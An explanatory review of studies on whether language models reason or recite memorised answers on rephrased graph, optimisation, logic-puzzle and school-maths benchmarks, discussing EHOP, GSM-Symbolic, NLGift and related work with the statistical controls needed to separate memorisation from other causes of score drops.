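For the travelling salesman, this accounts for the whole drop. R1 never gave a valid but overlong round trip in the standard versions. It gave no usable answer in 65.3% of the textbook instances and in 73.3% to 80.0% of the stories, so the stories seem to have made it think longer. A higher limit might reduce or even remove the 12-point gap.

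The knapsack failures look similar, although the published categories obscure this. R1's failures on the standard problem all count as valid but suboptimal, while most of its failures on the inverted problem count as breaking the rule. Empty answers would produce this pattern, because packing nothing satisfies a maximum weight but not a minimum.

However, the token limit doesn't explain R1's failures on inverted colouring, where only 19 of 93 were unusable answers. The 100 reviewed responses came mostly from other problems, since inverted textbook colouring makes up less than a tenth of R1's failures in this setting.

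Duchnowski and colleagues searched R1's reasoning for the name of the underlying problem or a closely related term, and found one about 70% of the time. When R1 worked without a solver, they found a match for the travelling salesman problem in 97% of textbook instances but 46% of stories. For colouring, the figures were 93% and 97%. R1's score also fell most on the travelling salesman problem, the one it recognised less often in stories. This fits the idea that recognition helps, but three problems are too few to establish a pattern.

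When R1 wrote solver programs, it scored slightly better on average on the story versions of colouring and knapsack than on the textbook versions. It did worse on the UN seating story, with 50.0% correct compared with 82.0% for the textbook travelling salesman. About half of the seating failures were programs that didn't run, and the others were answers in an unusable format; none was a wrong seating plan. In a review of 100 failed solver responses, R1 had ignored the instruction to stop after its answer in 41 cases, made a Python error (most often an unclosed bracket) in 32, and miscopied the problem in 20.

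### Do the models recite?

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models such as GPT-4o "seem to often recite when they appear to be reasoning", meaning that the models adapt solutions from their training data. The researchers make a weaker claim about R1 and Qwen3's thinking mode, whose scores vary across versions of a problem but are not consistently higher on the textbook version.

The stories alone are only weak evidence that the models are reciting. If they are, textbook problems should be easier than the same problems told as stories. On the random set they usually were, but only by about five points. The drops of 44 and 37 points came from translating problems into Python, and for colouring, changing the output format removed much of the drop. Stories also raised the scores of Llama and Qwen3 in some settings, which reciting can't explain without an additional cause, such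 as crashing code.

Inverted colouring gives better evidence that models rely on familiar problems. Models failed most when familiar words came with an unfamiliar rule, and a sizeable share of GPT-4o's wrong answers followed the familiar rule. These errors suggest that models apply a known problem type too readily, but they don't show that models recite their correct answers to ordinary textbook problems.

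R1 also makes reciting harder to distinguish from reasoning. Duchnowski and colleagues observe that it often solves a story by recognising the textbook problem in it and using a known strategy. They accept this as a valid way to solve EHOP, and a person who had taken a course on algorithms would probably do the same. They add that many real planning problems don't reduce to a single textbook problem, so a high score on EHOP wouldn't guarantee success on them.

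Failing a problem presented one way also doesn't mean a model lacks the skill. In one example from *GTA* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrongly judged whether two nodes were connected when the graph was described in sentences, but answered correctly when given lists of neighbours. The paper takes this as a sign that the model could do the task once the format suited it. However, the example covers only one graph, and a second run might have gone differently.

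### Designing the algorithm first

Many older graph benchmarks ask a model to carry out an algorithm by hand, and the number of steps may matter more than the story. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, had GPT-4o-mini design an algorithm and then write code for it. Their method has four steps:

1. The model rewrites the problem without its data and specifies the form of the input and output.
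2. It writes a program that extracts the graph from the original text.
3. It designs an algorithm in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.
4. It turns the pseudocode into Python, which runs on the extracted graph.

With this method, GPT-4o-mini nearly solved most of the older benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini alone | Design, then code |
|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 41.4% | 99.3% |
| Talk Like a Graph | 61.3% | 99.9% |
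| GraphInstruct | 59.9% | 99.9% |
| GraphWiz | 51.6% | 92.7% |
| GraphArena | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| GraphAlgorithm | 14.3% | 33.7% |

On NLGraph's shortest-path problems, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini evidently had a correct method for finding shortest paths but made mistakes when carrying it out in prose. GraphArena's score is also interesting because its nodes have real names. The extraction program must handle the spaces and full stops in those names, but the algorithm doesn't use their meanings.

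The last row is for GraphAlgorithm, a new benchmark that Hu and colleagues made because the others had become too easy. It has 239 problems and 3,041 test instances from the programming competition sites Codeforces, AtCoder, CodeChef and Kattis. The problems are often described as real-world situations, and most need a new algorithm or a variation on a standard one. GraphWiz, a model trained on nine standard graph tasks, scored 0%.

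GraphAlgorithm has no plain versions of its problems, so it can't show how much the stories matter. The drop from nearly 100% to 33.7% could come entirely from harder algorithms. Some problems have no story, including the paper's printed example, which is about line segments and trees. Stronger reasoning models did considerably better at the design step, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies there.

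Letting a model write code also changes what a rephrasing test measures. If the model nearly always solves the plain version, a drop on the story version mostly reflects errors in translating the story or extracting its data. GPT-4o's solver programs in EHOP show that such errors can be large. The method of Hu and colleagues deals with the story only in the first step, so a mistake there would carry over to every later step.

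Evidence from 2026 is more scattered. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) cites EHOP as a sign that models depend on familiar formulations, but EHOP's results are for the older models. GRIT has the newest scores for matched abstract and realistic wording, and most models did somewhat worse with the realistic wording.

Stories can also improve performance. *StoryCoder* (2026) rewrites programming problems as coherent narratives before a model solves them, and reports consistent gains across several benchmarks, though the gains are smaller on simple problems. Unlike EHOP's stories, which only put a fixed set of facts in a new setting, these narratives are also meant to organise the task.

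Recent models have also become much better at the design step. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, working on business problems such as managing stock and choosing which products to offer. In one product-selection problem, it recalled a theorem that gives the best selection under a standard model of customer choice, then noticed that the theorem didn't apply to this variant. R1 often failed to adjust in this way when the colouring rule was reversed. The example comes from selected transcripts, so it doesn't show how reliably the newer model notices such differences.

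## Telling memorisation from other causes of a drop

Suppose a model solves 85% of a benchmark's numbered items but only 79% of the same items told as parcel stories, and the test is large enough to rule out chance. The model may have recalled some of the numbered items from its training. But it may also be more used to textbook wording, rely on what it knows about cities named in the stories, such as Paris and Tokyo, or lose track of a longer text. The rewriting may also have introduced errors into some of the stories. Several of these causes can act at once, but researchers can tell them apart by making suitable changes to the test, because each cause would affect the results differently.

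| Possible cause | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the exact item | A gap only on items that were public before training ended | Freshly generated graphs |
| Familiarity with the textbook form | A gap on new graphs too, which shrinks if the story names the textbook problem | New graphs, with and without a hint |
| Conflicting real-world knowledge | Errors that follow real geography, and no gap with invented names | Invented names; true facts against false ones |
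| Harder reading | An equal drop for any text that is as long or has equally rare names | Length-matched text; a solver that runs on the graph the model extracted |
| Defective items | "Wrong" answers that are correct for the text as printed | A comparison of the edges |

### What new graphs rule out

A model can't recall an item that didn't exist when its training ended. If a program generates a graph today and the model does worse on the city version than on the numbered one, recall of that item can't be the cause. If misleading names, harder reading and defective items can't explain the gap either, it shows at most that the model depends on familiar forms, such as the words "node" and "weight" or the layout of a textbook exercise. EHOP and GRIT both start from random graphs, so their gaps can't show that a model memorised particular items unless it was trained after the benchmarks were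 published.

A randomly drawn graph may not be new to the model if it is very small. Four nodes allow only 64 sets of edges, or 11 if graphs that differ only in how their nodes are numbered count as the same. A model trained on graph exercises has probably seen them all. Adding random edge weights solves this problem, because whole-number weights from 1 to 10 allow 100,000 combinations for the five edges of the four-city graph.

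To detect recall, researchers need items that were public before the training, and new items from the same generator for comparison. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | Public items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered | 90% | 82% |
| Renamed | 80% | 78% |
| Gap | 10 points | 4 points |

Recall can't explain the four-point gap on the new items. The other six points are an estimate of how much the model gains from having seen the numbered wording of the public items:

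(90 − 80) − (82 − 78) = 6

This estimate is less precise than either gap. If each gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, as in the earlier example with 200 pairs, their difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points (2.6 × √2). A difference of six points would then not be statistically significant, so a test for recall needs more items than a test for a gap.

### Misleading names and harder reading

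The four-city problem can show whether a model relies on geography. Paris and Marseille stay at the two ends, and only the names of the middle nodes change. With Lyon as node 1 and Tokyo as node 2, real geography points to the wrong route. With Avignon as node 1 and Lyon as node 2, the shortest route is Paris, Lyon, Avignon, Marseille, which also makes sense geographically. A third version uses invented places. A model that relies on geography should do best when geography agrees with the weights, worst when it conflicts with them, and somewhere in between with invented names. If unfamiliar or long names are the only difficulty, the model should do about equally well on the two versions with real cities.

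A program can shuffle the names among the nodes of a graph of real facts. This keeps the structure and vocabulary the same but makes most of the statements false. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying partly on memorised facts. GRIT, EHOP and GraphArena don't include this comparison.

To control for length, researchers can add neutral sentences to the numbered version until it is as long as the story, and replace the numbers with meaningless codes that take up as many tokens as the names. To control for aliases, such as a second name for Tokyo, they can give some nodes in the numbered version two labels. If the numbered version then becomes as hard as the story, the drop came from the difficulty of reading the story rather than from the loss of textbook wording.

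Researchers can also have the model write down the edges it found and run a solver on that list. Suppose a model fails 100 stories. In 60 of them, the solver also gets a wrong answer from the model's list, so the model misread the graph. In the other 40, the solver gets the right answer, so the model had the information it needed but failed to find the route. The program should compare the model's edges with the correct ones, as well as checking the answers. Writing the list may also help the model solve the problem, so researchers should ask for it in both versions of the problem.

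If these controls leave part of the gap unexplained, the remaining explanation is familiarity with the textbook form. The most direct test for this is to tell the model what the underlying problem is. Duchnowski and colleagues did so in EHOP, and the hint clearly helped with only one of the stories.

### Two famous puzzles with new words

Logic puzzles that have been on the web for years are good material for a test of recall. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) used two of them, the Zebra and Einstein puzzles. Both describe five houses in a row whose owners differ in nationality, house colour, drink, pet and brand of tobacco. The solver uses a list of clues to work out what belongs in each house, filling in a grid of 25 cells. The score is the share of cells filled in correctly, and guessing scores 20% on average.

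Beyer and Reed kept the puzzle's logic the same in every version. They first reworded the clues in a uniform style, keeping all the nouns. They then replaced one to five of the categories, for instance drinks with hobbies. In another set of versions, they kept the categories but changed every entry, so that yellow became azure and the Norwegian became Dutch.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly, but their scores fell nearly to chance when all five categories or all the entries were new. DeepSeek-R1 still did well with two new categories but worse with more. On the Zebra puzzle, most models did better with the uniform wording than with the original text. They evidently didn't need the exact sentences, so if they recalled anything, it was probably the solution and the nouns that go with it.

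The best evidence for recall comes from R1's mistakes. Beyer and Reed read 20 of its wrong answers and found that in puzzles with some new categories, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. The clues connect the rows, so a solver working only from the clues would have no reason to do better on the rows with familiar words.

Newly generated puzzles provide a further check. The open-weight models did about as well on them as on the altered famous puzzles of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of these models, filled in 34% of the cells correctly in new five-by-five puzzles. The comparison is rough because the new puzzles include harder kinds of clue. Beyer and Reed also didn't test new puzzles on the GPT models or R1, which had the most striking drops.

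Ambiguous wording may explain part of the drop. One clue in the Einstein puzzle puts the green house "on the left of" the white one, and the intended meaning is directly to the left. If it can also mean somewhere to the left, the puzzle has other solutions, including this one:

| House | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Green | Blue | White | Yellow | Red |
| Nationality | Norwegian | German | Swede | Dane | Brit |
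| Drink | Coffee | Water | Milk | Tea | Beer |
| Tobacco | Pall Mall | Prince | Blend | Dunhill | Bluemaster |
| Pet | Birds | Cats | Dogs | Fish | Horses |

This grid satisfies all the other clues but agrees with the official solution in only six of the 25 cells. A model that found it would score 24%, which looks like guessing. A model that remembers the official solution avoids this problem in the original version but not in the reworded one. Beyer and Reed report that the GPT models misread clues about position in 28% of the failures they reviewed, often in this way. However, 78% of the GPT failures contained what they call pseudo-reasoning, in which the conclusions don't follow from the premises. Ambiguity therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop, and it doesn't explain why R1 did well only in the familiar rows.

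The automatic replacement also produced some strange words. In one version, "blue" became "motorbike", which turned the brand Bluemaster into "motorbikemaster", while the other brands became jobs such as librarian. More importantly, the study used only two famous puzzles, with three attempts or variants for each condition. The results are good evidence that these models had memorised these puzzles, but they can't show how much recall adds to the models' scores on a whole benchmark.

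### School problems with new numbers

A larger test of recall uses GSM8K, the public set of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. It compared 25 models' accuracy on the originals with their average accuracy on the new versions.

Accuracy fell for most models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped from 53.0% to 41.4%, and the newer Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%, and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also propose that current models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

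Changing only the names kept the scores much closer to the original accuracy. This change is the most like renaming the nodes of a graph, and it doesn't tell us much about recall. A model that remembers the answer 14 to a problem about Sophie's toys can still give it if Sophie becomes Anna. Changing the numbers is a better test of recall because it makes the remembered answer wrong, but the new problem may also be harder.

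Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found that this had happened in the one template printed in the paper. The original problem has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, with 62 toys in total. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can't generate the original problem.

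Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two of the models made mistakes in additions of different lengths and used this to estimate the effect of the larger numbers. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the estimated difference is only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template, so they don't establish the size of the effect across all 100, but they show that arithmetic errors could produce a drop that looks like memorisation.

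The statistics are also in dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 new sets differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But a score of 88 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.2 points, more than half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because the published table lists identical scores on the new problems for a base model and its fine-tuned version, probably by mistake. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but defend their own.

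Without results for each question, Ivanova and colleagues couldn't run a paired test. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, obtained those results by running 20 of the open-weight models again. Their fuller statistical model is

log [P(correct) / P(wrong)] = a + bV + cL + uₜ

where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, L measures the size of the numbers in the question, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. If b is negative, the new versions are harder even after allowing for larger numbers. L is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. For the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, it is about 5.1. If the numbers are 40, 50, 60 and 250, it rises to about 7.5.

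Długosz and colleagues found a significant change for eight of the 20 models before they took the size of the numbers into account. About one such result would be expected by chance, so the effect is probably real in some models. The numbers in the new versions were larger overall, and allowing for this made the change non-significant in four of the eight. The change in those four models may not be zero, especially with only 100 original problems, but the drop is no longer good evidence of memorisation.

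Długosz and colleagues then tried other prompts on the eight models. In two of the prompts, the model wrote a Python function and an interpreter did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared with these two prompts, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with finding the right steps. Gemma-2-9b, from Google, and Mathstral-7B, from Mistral, showed a drop only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers explained little of it. The researchers conclude that these two models rely on patterns from training, but acknowledge that sensitivity to the prompt's format could have a similar effect. None of the eight models has more than 30 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

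### When an added clause is not irrelevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause meant to have no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on problems with such clauses. Adding a clause goes beyond rephrasing, but the dispute over this result shows how flawed problems can make a model appear to reason badly.

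*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original items weren't public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems, and these produced almost the same drop as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then rejected any clause that it judged a reasonable solver might take into account. One of these said that a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could affect his total. Only 117 items passed, and on these the drop was between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from zero.

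The repeat is strong evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, at least for clauses like these. But 117 items can't rule out a small effect, and the filter may also have removed some fair tests. For example, it rejected a clause about last month's sale price, although a question about today's cost has a clear answer. In the original study, o1-preview made a real mistake of this kind when it reduced current prices because goods had been 10% cheaper a year earlier. The two models that judged the clauses often disagreed, with one keeping 36% of them and the other 12%, but both selections gave the same result. Ambiguity is also a risk when researchers add neutral sentences to a graph problem to match its length, since a remark about a closed road between two cities, for instance, would not be neutral.

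### Training on one form and testing on another

Researchers rarely know what a commercial model has seen in training, but they can control part of what it sees by doing some of the training themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, introduced NLGift, a set of 37,000 problems for this purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 500 graph problems in one form, then tested them on 500 problems in either the same form or a different one.

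Two of the forms list the edges individually, one as connections between numbered nodes and the other as friendships between people such as Alice and Carol. The table shows accuracy at deciding whether a path joins two nodes, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Model and training | Numbered nodes | Friends | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on numbered nodes | 95.8% | 82.6% | 13.2 |
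| GPT-3.5, trained on friends | 89.2% | 95.0% | −5.8 |
| Llama 2, no extra training | 52.2% | 51.6% | 0.6 |
| Llama 2, trained on numbered nodes | 67.2% | 51.8% | 15.4 |
| Llama 2, trained on friends | 50.0% | 69.4% | −19.4 |

Training on either form produced a gap in favour of that form. The test problems were separate from the training problems, so familiarity with a form can produce a gap of 13 or 15 points without any recall of the items. This is the clearest evidence that gaps on new random graphs are a sign of dependence on form.

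To measure how much of the training carried over, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the share of the possible improvement:

share recovered = (A_other − A_before) / (A_same − A_before)

The share of the training gain that carries over from one form to another is (A_other − A_before) / (A_same − A_before). All three terms are accuracies on the test form: A_before without extra training, A_other after training on a different form, and A_same after training on the test form. For GPT-3.5 on the friends version, the share is (82.6 − 73.6) / (95.0 − 73.6), or 42%, so some of what it learned was useful in the other form. For Llama 2 the share is about 1%, so it learned almost nothing that carried over on this task.

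Across all changes of wording, training on one form significantly improved performance on another in 33 of 48 comparisons, but it recovered at least 80% of the possible improvement in only ten. Some of these comparisons also changed how the text groups the edges. Transfer between tasks, such as from finding shortest paths to finding the maximum flow through a network, was weaker. Only eight of 24 comparisons showed a significant improvement, and none reached 80%.

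Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested the models on problems with an implicit graph, such as factual questions that take several steps and plans for everyday activities. Training on artificial graphs made the results significantly better in only 6% of these comparisons and worse in 69%. Solving these problems takes much more than adapting to new names, so the failures are weaker evidence about the effect of surface wording. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, and the fine-tuning used only small samples, so the direction of the effect probably applies more widely than its size.

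### New labels for old answers

A model may also learn to link a graph directly to an answer and make little use of the question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, tested six models for this. In these models, a separate network turns the graph into vectors, called graph tokens. The language model receives these tokens, rather than the edges as text, along with a written question. A typical task is to assign a paper in a citation network to its field.

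Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the question in four ways. They reworded it, replaced the class labels with new ones, asked for the least probable class instead of the right one, or replaced the question with an unrelated sentence about ducks planning a concert. The new labels included "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", a broader class that covered the old label "Machine Learning". The last two columns show how often the model did not repeat its earlier correct label and how often it gave no class label at all.

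| Model | Original | Reworded | New labels | Least probable | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3% | 81.5% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| GOFA | 70.0% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GraphGPT | 54.0% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 70.7% | 91.1% |
| InstructGLM | 82.4% | 56.4% | Unusable | 14.6% | Unusable |

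LLaGA's low score with new labels doesn't prove that it repeated the old ones, because any other wrong or unreadable answer also lowers the score. The last two columns are better evidence. When the question asked for the least probable class, LLaGA gave the same label as before for 97% of the papers it had originally classified correctly. It also gave a class label in response to 97% of the sentences about ducks. High scores in these columns are less informative, because a blank or meaningless answer counts as a success.

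GOFA behaved similarly in these two tests, although it handled both new wording and new labels well. A rephrasing test alone would not have shown that it was largely ignoring the question. These models were specially trained on a narrow set of tasks, and their results don't carry over to general models that read graphs as text. GPT-3.5, given the papers' titles and abstracts as text, avoided repeating its earlier label in 90% of cases on average.

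### Why a zero gap does not clear a benchmark

Zhang, Yu and colleagues then trained LLaGA on more varied questions, including reworded ones and ones with new labels. Its accuracy with new labels rose to 89.9%, slightly above its accuracy on the original question. But when asked for the least probable class, it still repeated its old answer 98% of the time, and it answered every sentence about ducks with a class label. The training had removed the drop in accuracy on the kinds of change it covered, but the model's answers still depended little on what it was asked.

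If the training data contain paraphrases of a public benchmark's items, a model may learn solutions that it can still recall when the items are reworded again. It will then do well on both the original items and their rephrased versions, so the gap between the two scores will be close to zero and won't reveal the memorisation. A search for exact copies won't find the paraphrases either.

Renaming the nodes in a graph problem is especially likely to miss memorisation when the answer is a number. In the four-city problem, both versions have the weights 4, 2, 1, 5 and 8 and the answer 8. A model that has memorised the weights and the answer doesn't need the node numbers, so renaming the nodes won't expose the memorisation. Changing the weights would expose it, but the researcher would have to check that the new problem is equally hard.

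Comparing scores on public and new items is necessary even when a model does equally well on the original and rephrased versions, because a rephrasing test alone can miss memorisation. Suppose a model scores 90% on both versions of the public items but 78% on both versions of new items, made with graphs from the same generator. If the two sets are equally hard, the most likely reason for the 12-point difference is that the model has seen the public items or close copies of them.

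### The comparison with people

One objection to all these tests is that people depend on surface wording too. Someone who knows France may overlook the route through Tokyo, and a long story about a tournament is more tiring to read than a list of edges. If people can reason and still do worse on some versions, a drop in a model's score can't show that the model doesn't reason.

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil who really understood mathematics would not show so much variation when only the names change, but they didn't test any pupils. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people also make arithmetic mistakes and copy numbers wrongly when they solve the same kind of problem again. Some variation is normal for any imperfect solver, which is a good objection to the strongest claims.

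The gap matters even if some people would also find the rephrased problems harder. A company that uses scores on numbered graphs to choose a model for planning deliveries needs to know whether the model will do as well with depots and charges. The comparison with people also does little to weaken evidence of recall. If a person filled in the familiar rows of the Zebra puzzle perfectly and failed in the others, we would suspect that person too of having memorised the solution.

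A fair comparison would give people and models the same pairs of problems and look at their mistakes as well as their scores. People could use pencil and paper to write down the edges before solving each problem, so that they don't have to keep the whole graph in their heads. If both groups were misled by Paris and Tokyo but only the models did worse with invented places, the two gaps would have different causes even if they were equally large.
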